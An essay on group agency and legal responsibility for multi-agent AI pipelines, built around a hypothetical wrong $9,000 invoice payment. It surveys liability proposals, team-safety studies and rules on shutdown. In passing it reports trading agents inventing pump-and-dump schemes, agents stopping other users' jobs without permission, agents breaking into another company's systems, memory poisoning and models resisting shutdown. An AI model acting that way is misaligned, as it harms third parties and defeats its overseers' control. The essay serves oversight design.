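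The best argument that many things can be an agent together without composing a single object starts from List's conditions for agency. These require representations, goals and actions that fit them, but don't include being a single object. Van Inwagen accepts that many simples, which are things without parts, can together hold up a sitter without composing a chair. It seems that many things could store a judgment and carry out a plan together in the same way.

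Van Inwagen's claim about thinking is most convincing for pains and other experiences, which seem to need a single subject. Pettit says groups have no perception, memory or sentience of their own, and describes them as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". We could therefore agree with Van Inwagen that whatever has experiences must be one thing, and still hold that the members of a company are together an agent in this more limited sense.

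This option has a problem, because groups change their members. A company can outlive all its founders, and a promise it made in March binds people who join in June. If the agent is just the present members taken together, then new people are keeping a promise that other people made. We can explain this by pointing to the company's records and its practice of following them, but then what lasts is a series of groups connected by records, which isn't quite what Pettit had in mind. On Van Inwagen's view, even the members of a pipeline aren't objects, so the things acting together would have to be simples in the hardware, and these would change from one call to the next.

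Olson's objection to living programs also applies to the view that a company is an abstract structure, because it is hard to see how an abstract pattern could change its mind or sign a contract. This is a problem for anyone who tries to avoid the choice by saying that a company is an immaterial object, such as an abstract structure, and so falls outside Van Inwagen's question, which is only about material things.

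If being an agent means acting on coherent goals and beliefs, it seems better not to require that an agent be a single object. Whether behaviour fits a set of goals and beliefs doesn't depend on whether the things producing it compose a single object. People who reserve "agent" for a being with its own point of view have more reason to side with Van Inwagen.

### Agents inside agents

In Pettit's account, people believe things to varying degrees, but groups have only yes-or-no judgments, and only on matters related to their purpose. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, a post in the form of a conversation with Claude, calls for a mathematical theory that would describe agents at every level in the same terms. He hopes it would do for agents made of agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation.

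Kulveit wants a theory of how agents can make up a larger agent. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should represent beliefs and goals at each level, including goals about other levels, such as a company's goal of having more loyal employees. It should also cover cases where the whole gains agency at its parts' expense. Ideally, it could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Kulveit is attracted to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, but he doesn't claim that it meets all these requirements.

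He admits he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes a real "superagent" from several agents that happen to be together. In practice, he asks whether it is useful to model the collective as an agent. This leaves open how useful the model has to be, for what purpose, and what to do when a model of the parts and a model of the whole make different predictions.

A reader's comment on Kulveit's post offers a toy model that gives definite answers. A decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. Flipping could be the single best option for one of them if it believes that the other will anticipate any fixed choice and exploit it. Now treat the pair as one agent that makes both choices. If both flip, the four possible results are equally likely, and whatever utility $u$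 the pair assigns to them,

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)\big) \le \max\{u(HH), u(HT), u(TH), u(TT)\}$$

Some fixed pair of choices is therefore at least as good as flipping, so flipping is never the single best option. The two agents can show intent separately but not together. The model is very simple and covers only one decision, so we can't use it to determine whether a group would stand by its judgments the next day.

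*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a more developed test, building on the causal diagrams of Kenton and colleagues. It treats a group as a collective agent when we can successfully predict what the group does by modeling it as rational and goal-directed. The members needn't share a goal, so a market of buyers and sellers could qualify. We might then count the two trading programs as two agents when predicting the price of parts and as one when predicting how many parts reach the factory.

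The test compares a detailed model of the parts with a simpler model of the whole. One translation, $\tau$, turns the values $V$ of the detailed variables into values $V^*$ of the simpler ones. Another, $\omega$, turns a change $y$ in the parts' mechanisms into a change in the whole's. In simplified notation, the simpler model is valid if, for every change that $\omega$ covers,

$$P_{\text{parts}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{whole}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big)$$

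A simplification is valid only if changing the parts and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the simpler model. Kenton and colleagues had offered both a two-agent and a one-agent diagram of the actor-critic system. Jørgensen and colleagues use this condition to explain the system, proving that the one-agent diagram is a valid simplification of the two-agent one and that its single agent maximises reward.

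They also tried an approximate version of the test on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens voted on how much it should pollute. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect.

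| How each country decided | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, in which voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

So the same citizens can look like one agent under one voting rule and not under another. But the random rule is hard to predict partly because it is random, and a country ruled by one *fixed* citizen might be very easy to model as an agent. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that the group's attitudes draw on the attitudes of many members.

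Close coordination doesn't show that a group is an agent either. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to measure how far a team of models acts as an integrated unit, but a team could be closely coordinated without lasting judgments or goals.

Jørgensen and colleagues leave several choices to whoever applies their test, including which changes to try, how accurate the predictions must be and what counts as rational. A group can also pass the test only because the translation $\omega$ is very flexible. In the pollution simulation, a neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences altered each country's preferences. If an auditor used the same method on the invoice system, a flexible enough network might assign the system a new "goal" after every change to the workers' instructions. The auditor should therefore fit the translation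 on some changes and test it on others.

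## Deciding who is responsible when the parts act together

A court could decide who owes the $9,000 without deciding whether the invoice system is a group agent, or even whether it is one thing. It would need only what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity to find the people behind the payment. It would also need thick identity if it wanted to penalise the AI system itself. Good records can help a court identify who was behind a payment, but not which components share a goal.

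### Tracing the payment

Suppose the company owed the $9,000 to a supplier, Alder, and the money went to somebody else. Alder still wants its money. The company wants to know whether it can recover its loss from the recipient, the vendor that built the pipeline, or either of the two companies whose models the pipeline runs.

Alder's claim is simple, because the contract shows who owed the money and the bank's records show that Alder never got it. The company needs a more detailed log to support its own claims.

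| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Which worker made call 47? | An identifier for each instance and each call, with the time |
| What were its instructions? | The planner's message and the standing instructions, with the name of whoever last changed them |
| What information did it have? | The invoice, search results and memory records in its context, in the version it received |
| What did it request? | Its request to the payments tool, linked to the bank's reference number |
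| Did the checker approve? | The text that reached the checker, its reply, and a time earlier than the payment |
| Who was operating the system? | The account and credentials behind the payment, and their owner |
| Whose models took part? | The supplier and exact version of the model behind each call |

The software has to assign the identifiers itself, because a developer may have given all four workers the same name. The table does not depend on whether the components compose anything. Even if Van Inwagen is right that the data centre contains only simples, one can still use the same records to trace the payment to the same companies.

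With a full log, the company could work out which of the three explanations for call 47 is correct, and so who may be responsible. If the worker misread a clear invoice, the company may have a complaint against the model's supplier, or may itself be at fault for choosing an unsuitable model. If the planner's message was wrong, the company should look at who wrote the planner's instructions. If the memory store held a false record, somebody has to find out how it got there, since a fraudster may have hidden it in an earlier invoice.

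The software deleted the workers' contexts, which were the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. The planner's message may survive in the planner's own context. The false record may still be in the memory store, but engineers can't tell whether the worker retrieved it or whether someone has edited it since. They also can't replay call 47 without its full context. If they had it, they could run the call 100 times with the suspect record and 100 times without it. They would need many runs because a model's output varies. If the wrong payment appeared 90 times with the record and twice without, the record very probably caused the original error.

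None of this affects Alder, who can still demand payment from the company. The missing contexts matter when the company and the vendor argue about who should bear the loss. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, describes an old rule that might help. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, the victim doesn't have to prove that the warehouse owner was careless. The owner has to explain what happened, because he knows more about it. A court could similarly require an explanation from whoever set the software to delete the contexts.

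Even a perfect log records only what led to what, not who should be held responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests assigning responsibility by a "downstream principle", under which each part of a system is responsible for accepting or rejecting what reaches it. The harness receives the model's request and either runs the payments tool or doesn't, so most of the responsibility falls on the harness, which stands in for its designer's intentions. An agreement can then transfer responsibility for safe use to the customer, except for serious bugs. The principle works well for call 47 if a simple rule in the harness could have held back any large payment to a new account. It is less convincing when a tool returns a false result that nothing downstream could have detected.

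Real cases will also involve people who don't want to be traced. In the home internet story, a Claude build that nobody claims appears in the logs. Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses an AI system risks liability, so they all have some reason to want its actions to be hard to trace. Starting a new instance under a false name is also far easier than stealing a human identity. A log of names that the parties typed in themselves is therefore not enough, and outsiders need some way to check those names.

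### Why finding a person may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues think that law will also have to influence AI systems directly. The person behind an AI system may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, or may have taken every reasonable care and still been unable to predict what the system would do. Arbel and colleagues cite stock-trading agents that developed pump-and-dump schemes (pushing up the price of a stock to sell it to others) without being asked to. Checking every decision might have prevented this, but then there would be little point in using an agent.

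The argument for penalizing an AI system itself draws on a comparison with employment. If a Wal-Mart employee kills people, the courts may hold Wal-Mart liable for careless hiring, but they also punish the employee, who could easily have prevented the deaths by not killing anyone. It would be perverse if the courts could punish only Wal-Mart. Similarly, if an AI system pursues a goal and a penalty would set that goal back, the system should tend to avoid whatever brings the penalty. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to fear anything.

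A penalty works in this way only if it reaches whatever has the goal, as the twins Anna and Betty showed. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ measure how far each twin gets what she wants. A fine on Anna lowers $u_A$, which doesn't matter to Betty if she cares only about $u_B$. But suppose that both twins care only about

$$\max(u_A, u_B)$$

which is the larger of the two. Fining one twin then makes no difference to either of them as long as the other still succeeds, and Anna might even give Betty all her money before the court could take it. The count has to follow the structure of the twins' goals, because the same two bodies are two targets in one case and a single target in the other.

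A Brazilian court faced a similar problem with real identical twins. A DNA test couldn't show which twin was a child's father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. The child got support, but one of the men was presumably paying for his brother's child.

The four workers could resemble either pair of twins. If their shared goal is to get the invoices paid, no matter which of them does it, suspending the worker behind call 47 doesn't hinder that goal, because the planner will give its invoices to another worker. A penalty would have to reduce what all four can do. If each worker's goal is instead to pay the most invoices itself, suspending one does hinder its goal, and penalising all four would punish three that had done nothing wrong.

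A further problem is that the worker behind call 47, unlike a human twin, no longer exists, so a penalty imposed on Tuesday can't affect it. A penalty could only have worked on Monday, as a threat to something the worker cared about that would outlast it, such as the system's budget.

### A company that AI systems run

Nobody can yet reliably read goals from a model's weights, so Arbel and colleagues propose a legal arrangement that doesn't require doing so. Their *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

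An A-corp would act through digital keys. An AI manager would receive a master key, allowing it to do anything the A-corp may legally do. The manager could also issue and cancel *tokens*, which carry narrower permissions. Banks and other outsiders could check a key or token against a public registry. Whatever an AI system did with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a disobedient subagent.

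If the invoice system were an A-corp, the planner might hold the master key and give each worker a token for payments of up to $5,000. The bank would then have refused the $9,000 payment automatically. If a worker's token did allow $9,000, the record would show who had issued it. A valid token doesn't make a payment correct, though. The bank would still have accepted a $4,000 payment to the wrong supplier.

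This would solve the thin problem, because every key can be traced to an A-corp and every A-corp to its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect it to solve the thick problem too, through incentives and selection.

The incentives arise because an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything. A manager that holds the master key can lose both if it shares the key with an AI system that has other goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine one Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key. It might let the Copenhagen instance book a car to the airport, and grant it wider permissions only once there is reason to trust it. AI systems with different goals could still work for the A-corp in junior roles, and in return it might let them spend some of its resources on their own goals. The A-corp as a whole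 should then act on the goals of those who control it, as a company tends to follow its founders.

Selection is meant to deal with the mistakes. If two managers with conflicting goals both get full control of an A-corp, each has reason to spend its money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of funds and can no longer pay for the computing power its managers run on. The A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose managers have compatible goals.

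The argument from incentives assumes much of what it is supposed to show, because it starts with a manager that already has stable goals and can protect them. Giving the planner a key won't make its goals coherent if they change from one call to the next. Competence matters too. The OpenLife agents also depended on a budget to keep running, and none earned enough to cover its costs.

Selection can work even if the manager isn't coherent at the start, but it takes time, and every A-corp that fails may leave creditors unpaid. It also favours whatever keeps an A-corp solvent. A well-organised fraud can be coherent, and it will fail only if someone catches it. Arbel and colleagues accept that the individual instances may keep some goals of their own, so an A-corp might become a useful target for penalties without being a fully unified agent.

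### The case for holding only people and firms responsible

Many lawyers think it is a mistake to penalize software at all. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause injuries. He thinks this is difficult because the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer and several programmers may all have contributed, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the particular injury. Making them pay without proof of fault would avoid that difficulty, but he worries that it could discourage innovation.

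Calo agrees that "little is gained, and much is arguably lost" by pretending that the robots of his day had intentions. He criticises a theory that would have courts treat software as if it had intentions, because doing so sometimes serves the law's purposes and sometimes defeats them, and the theory doesn't explain how to tell which. But he also sees the gap that worries Arbel and colleagues. One of his examples is an artist's program that bought random items on Amazon. If such a program bought something illegal, there could be a victim but no person whose state of mind fits the offence.

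Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give a more practical reason for leaving responsibility with companies: they would like to get rid of it. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he claimed it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument. Desai and Riedl fear that the more the law treats software as an agent in its own right, the more often such arguments will succeed.

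Desai and Riedl also think that ordinary software engineering already provides much of what the law needs. A service that makes phone calls or takes payments normally requires an account and an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the customer whose program is making the request. Someone who wants an AI agent to act anonymously therefore has to create false accounts or hijack real ones, as spammers already do. But they think loyalty is missing. A human agent has a duty not to secretly serve someone else's interests, and they want developers to train AI agents to respect the same duty. This applies to the vendor whose hidden instructions made the invoice system pay suppliers early. The company could blame the vendor for the conflict of interest without deciding how many agents the vendor had built.

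Balkin limits his claim to "this early point in history". Arbel and colleagues reply that AI systems already make many decisions that no human reviews. They argue that making a human pay for a harm deters nothing if nobody could practicably have prevented it. That seems too strong. A company that had to cover the loss from every wrong payment might be unable to prevent a particular one, but it could lower the payment limit, add a clerk or use the system for fewer invoices. So holding firms liable without fault can reduce harm even when nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Liability won't help if the owner is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and direct control over an AI system's money would be most useful in those cases.

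Arbel and colleagues also respond to the worry about liability shields. The owners of an A-corp would risk losing what they had invested, and courts could make them pay personally if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little money for its business or had told it to break the law. In ordinary cases, though, the shield would still protect owners. If an A-corp with $2,000 owed Alder $9,000 and its owner had done nothing improper, Alder would lose $7,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

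### How the law stands in 2026

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that no established legal doctrine yet covers failures by autonomous AI agents. Scholars have suggested using existing rules against the companies that develop these agents. Under product liability, a developer pays for harm that a defective design causes. Under the law of unjust enrichment, a court can take away profits that a developer made unfairly at other people's expense. Both rules apply to the company and don't require anyone to count the agents inside its product.

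Recent decisions also deal with companies, including the 2024 Air Canada ruling. Desai and Riedl report that in March 2026 a US court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI shopping agent had been using Amazon's website without disclosing that it was an AI agent. The order doesn't settle the case, but it shows that businesses want to know when they are dealing with an AI agent and will go to court over it.

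No general public register shows who is responsible for an AI agent. People trace agents through API keys, customer accounts and payment details, which belong to whichever company issued them. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, and Arbel and colleagues' registry would go further by listing what each agent may do. Under their plan, anyone dealing with an AI agent could check its A-corp's identity, while the owner's name would usually stay private unless an investigation required it. Arbel and colleagues expect governments will eventually have to make registration compulsory, because fraudsters won't register voluntarily and pedestrians can't check an AI driver's credentials before an accident.

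Identifiers of this kind support thin identity, but they don't show who shares goals with whom. Anna and Betty could each have a valid identity card, and the court would still not know whether to fine one of them or both.

Arbel and colleagues point out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software, although Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but it doesn't define what counts as the model evading their control when thousands of instances are running at once.

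Argentina may go further. Its president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category of company for AI-run businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) describes companies without employees, which autonomous systems would manage using blockchains.

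These companies would still need humans. The bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) describes the same companies as having limited liability and tax advantages. Both descriptions could be accurate if the limit protects investors but not the promoter. The proposal was still a bill in late September, and Culshaw (2026) reported in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* that technology analysts were calling it a leap into the void.

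If the promoter's liability is unlimited, the Argentine plan would protect Alder better than an A-corp, because a person would always owe the whole $9,000. It would be less help in deciding whether the AI systems inside the company shared any goals.

### What a legal rule can create

The law treats a company as a single actor even though it is not alive. A company can own a building, break a contract and outlast its original staff. A court can hold it responsible for wrongdoing by its employees even if nobody can identify which one did it. A parliament could pass a law giving the invoice system the same status.

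Van Inwagen has no reason to object to a law that treats the components as one party for liability, because the law wouldn't imply that they compose an object. On his view, it couldn't make them compose one either, since other people's decisions don't affect what composes what. The law can therefore treat the components as one party whether or not they meet the life criterion.

Life helps courts identify human wrongdoers because a person's goals normally stay with one living body, so a court that has found the right body has also found the right agent to punish. This link between body and agent is so reliable that lawyers rarely need to think about it. It fails for AI systems, whose goals may be spread over many machines or shared by many copies, and applying the life criterion to the machines doesn't replace it.

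A legal rule can make a group of things a party that can be sued without making the group able to respond to a penalty. Suppose a parliament registered the thermostat in Oslo, the chess program in Lima and the cash machine in Leeds as one company with its own bank account. If the cash machine gave a customer too little money, a court could order the company to repay the difference. This would be useful, since compensation requires only that the money be there. But the three machines would not respond to any fine. If their owner repaired the cash machine to avoid another one, the owner would be responding to the penalty.

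Ordinary companies respond to fines because they employ people who read the judgment, care about the money or their jobs, and have the power to change what the company does. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to fill this role in an A-corp. In their online simulation, language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This is some evidence for that expectation, but a model may become more careful just because a prompt mentions penalties.

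An auditor could test the invoice system more strictly by keeping the wording the same and changing only who bears the loss. Before each batch of test invoices, the auditor would tell the workers that a wrong payment will cut the computing budget of the worker that made it, of one other worker, or of all four. If each worker's goal is only its own success, it should be more careful whenever its own budget is at risk and ignore threats to another worker's budget alone. If the workers' goal is only that at least one of them can get the invoices paid, they should be more careful only when all four would lose budget. If the threats make no difference, the company's staff are a better target for a penalty than anything in the pipeline.

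## Choosing what to test, monitor and stop

The company can try to prevent another wrong payment before anyone settles who should pay for the first. It has to choose what to test before use, what to monitor during use, and what to stop when something goes wrong, and it can choose a different unit for each. The unit could be a single call, an instance, a whole run, or the lasting system, meaning everything that carries over between runs, including the memory store, the instructions and whatever starts the runs.

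| Unit | Test before use | Watch in use | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Give a worker one invoice and check its answer | Hold back any payment above a limit | Refuse the request |
| Instance | Give a worker a full day's invoices | Look for mistakes that build up in its context | Close the worker |
| Run | Let all the components process invoices with a test account | Compare payments across workers | Stop the planner, the workers and their requests to the checker |
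| Lasting system | Repeat runs with the same memory store, after planting a false record | Track changes to records and instructions | Also stop whatever starts new runs, and isolate the memory store |

Checks on single calls are fast and use few resources, and a payment limit would have held back the $9,000. But if two workers each pay the same $4,000 invoice, both payments look correct until someone compares them. And if a fraudulent email changes a supplier's bank details in the memory store on Monday and a worker pays the new account on Thursday, nobody who looks at one run at a time will see the connection.

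Small risks also add up. If each call has a probability $p$ of a harmful error, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in Monday's 60 calls is

$$1-(1-p)^{60}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 45%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the planner and the workers run the same model and may read the same false record. The formula also covers only harm that comes from an error in a particular call, but a team can do harm even if every member does its own job well.

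### When each agent does only its own job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

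No program could meet both the safety requirement and the $100,000 budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to be safe enough, and that alone cost $108,000. Every agent or team therefore had to give up some safety or go over budget, and the researchers measured which it did.

In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, 5 for a fourth and 1 for a fifth.

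A second task was to recommend 50 news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't predict how a team of copies of a model will behave by testing one copy alone, and it can't safely assume that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

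Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group fail to deal with a problem that any of them would have dealt with alone. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. Those that did notice were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as someone else's.

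To estimate how much this mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues first compared safety scores across all five models. Single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then took account of whether anyone in a run had tested the whole program, which reduced the difference to 0.184. Adding whether anyone had noticed harm reduced it to 0.168, and adding whether anyone had tried to fix it left 0.039. The three behaviours together account for

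$$\frac{0.241-0.039}{0.241}\approx 84\%$$

of the gap. This calculation can't prove that the behaviours caused it, because a cautious manager might both order more tests and produce a safer program. Better evidence comes from changes that the researchers made themselves. When they had the manager make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit anyone's work, scores rose by 0.264, and more testing and fixing accounted for about three quarters of the rise. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

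The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with written safety requirements, which the manager gave to everyone. The requirements seem to have worked differently from the lead, by making each programmer more cautious, since they hardly changed how often anyone tested the program. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

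The study used only Claude models, and a Claude model labelled the transcripts. Still, it gives the company a reason to doubt that its checker is enough. The checker reviews payments, but no component is assigned to check whether Monday's run as a whole did what the company wanted. The company could assign that job to one component, give it the power to hold payments, and test whether it uses that power.

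### When each agent serves a different person

The programmers in those teams worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served all the users.

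The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible value. In the clinic, success meant giving an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooking the patient who had to move.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
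| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with each patient's facts given at once | 83% | 71% |
| A clinic's calendar, with the facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

The causes differed between cases. In the computing budget case, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, teams often had the necessary information but didn't use it. When the facts were spread over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed.

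In a fourth setting, personal assistants had to agree on a group order or booking in which one user had made a special request. In at least 94% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the final order, but in only 47% to 67% was it in that agent's context when it ordered. A monitor that checked only whether the message had been sent would have flagged at most 6% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the final order met the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun.

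Dividing the work doesn't have to make results worse. With better instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams reached 95% across all the scenarios, while the coordinator reached 84%. A company that uses several agents should therefore test the arrangement it plans to use, with its actual instructions and rules. But running 74 of the scenarios just once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, so most companies will have to test many single calls and only a few complete runs.

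### A joint result doesn't need a joint agent

Both studies found outcomes that nobody could have predicted by testing one agent alone. This doesn't show that a team is itself an agent with its own attitude to safety, because a traffic jam also depends on how drivers affect one another and has no goals.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small change to prompts improved a joint result. Each of 24 groups had nine agents, and each agent could request option A, request option B or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The researchers added a random number to each agent's prompt. When the agents in a group saw different numbers, the total number of requests for A hardly changed (158 out of 216, compared with 160 when they didn't),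 but the choices were distributed differently within groups, which let nine groups finish every job. This improvement doesn't suggest that the nine groups had become agents, and a monitor that tracked only how often agents chose A would have missed it.

Diffusion of responsibility is, if anything, evidence that a group is not one agent. If the nine agents building the sepsis program had been one agent with the goal of catching sepsis, we would expect a problem one of them noticed to affect what the others did. Instead, agents treated problems as outside their part of the work. A team with a safety lead behaved more like a single agent, but scoring similarly to one on one measure doesn't show that the team had shared beliefs or stood by joint decisions.

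Paliskara and colleagues gave their teams no shared goal. In the computing task, agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, yet these episodes usually had better overall results than others in the same scenario. A group can therefore do better as a whole while its members work against one another, which is another reason not to infer a common goal from a good result.

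The studies leave open whether any team is an agent, because they didn't test whether a team would change its plans when the consequences changed, or keep to a joint judgment the next day. The company can still act on their findings, because it needs to test how the components behave together regardless of whether they are one agent or nine.

### A law about models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, makes the model its main unit of regulation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must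 also assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

A $9,000 mistake is far too small for this law to cover, but the choice of unit would matter for a more dangerous pipeline. Suppose a company connects two firms' models, gives them a memory store and lets them run for months. The company hasn't trained a frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish a report. Each developer reports on its own model, and neither has to test the combination. Adding a hundred workers doesn't count towards the threshold, because the threshold measures only the calculations used to train a model.

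The law partly covers larger systems. It defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system", and making a model available for combination with other software counts as deploying it. Harm from such a combination is exempt only if the frontier model didn't materially contribute to it. Large developers must also manage risks from using their models internally, which should include risks from their own pipelines.

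Naming models also has practical advantages. A model usually has one developer, whom the state can find, and it exists before anyone uses it, whereas a run may last ten minutes and involve four companies. So it makes sense to keep the developer's duties attached to the model, and to give whoever assembles a powerful pipeline a separate duty to test the whole pipeline.

Some gaps in the law don't come from its choice of unit. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A duty to report on whole runs would have made no difference if the threshold had stayed the same.

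The question of units is more pressing for shutdown rules. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the governor's office, recommends that companies have verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law.

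If the state ordered a shutdown of the model behind our planner and workers, every other customer would lose the use of that model too. That may be right if the model is dangerous. But if the danger comes from a false record in one memory store, the order would stop thousands of harmless systems, and the company could bring the danger back the same day by connecting that memory store to another supplier's model.

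### A promise about weights

Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models also applies to a specific unit, the model's weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models before retiring them and to keep the transcripts. The commitment doesn't cover contexts, memory stores or customers' pipelines.

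Preserving a model's weights doesn't keep the model in service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to a retired model fail, and lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired on 5 August 2026. A pipeline that still called that model on Anthropic's own platforms would have stopped working that day, although the weights still exist. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but keeps available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't promise the same for every model.

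The essay *Model weight preservation* doubts that the commitment to preserve weights will make models less likely to resist shutdown, and compares the weights to a person's DNA. If you learned that a laboratory would keep your DNA and one day use it to create happy people, you wouldn't expect to survive as one of them. An AI agent might reason the same way about its weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model's weights, unlike a person's DNA, hold much of its psychology. The essay replies that even an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't help you survive.

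The essay sets aside memory outside the weights, partly on the grounds that such memory preserves little of a model's psychology. That may be true of a short chat, but it is less convincing for a pipeline that has run for a year, because its instructions and records distinguish it from every other system using the same model. If such a pipeline had goals, a promise about weights would leave out much of what made them its own.

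*Model weight preservation* also describes an objection from Olle Häggström, who imagines a company discovering that a model can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights would then be reckless, because someone might steal them. For most incidents, though, preserved weights would help investigators, who could rerun call 47 on the original model years later if somebody had also saved the worker's context.

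### Stopping the invoice system

Suppose the $9,000 went to the wrong account because of a false record in the memory store, and the company's staff respond on Monday evening by closing all six instances. They have also set a timer to start a new run at eight each morning, so on Tuesday a new planner starts four workers, and one of them reads the false record and pays the wrong account again. Closing the checker's instance also achieves little, because the checking service works for another company too and starts a new instance when the next request arrives.

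The earlier table of what restores what helps here, even though the invoice system failed the test of self-maintenance. Write $x \to y$ if $x$ can restart or restore $y$, and let $H$ be everything the staff stop. Nothing outside $H$ can undo the halt if

$$\forall y \in H\ \forall x\,(x \to y \Rightarrow x \in H)$$

Stopping only the workers fails this condition because the planner can restart them. Stopping the planner as well still fails because the timer can restart it. Once the timer is off, only the staff can restart the planner, so they have to agree not to. If engineers had added the supervisor program, it and the planner could restart each other, so the engineers would have to stop both together.

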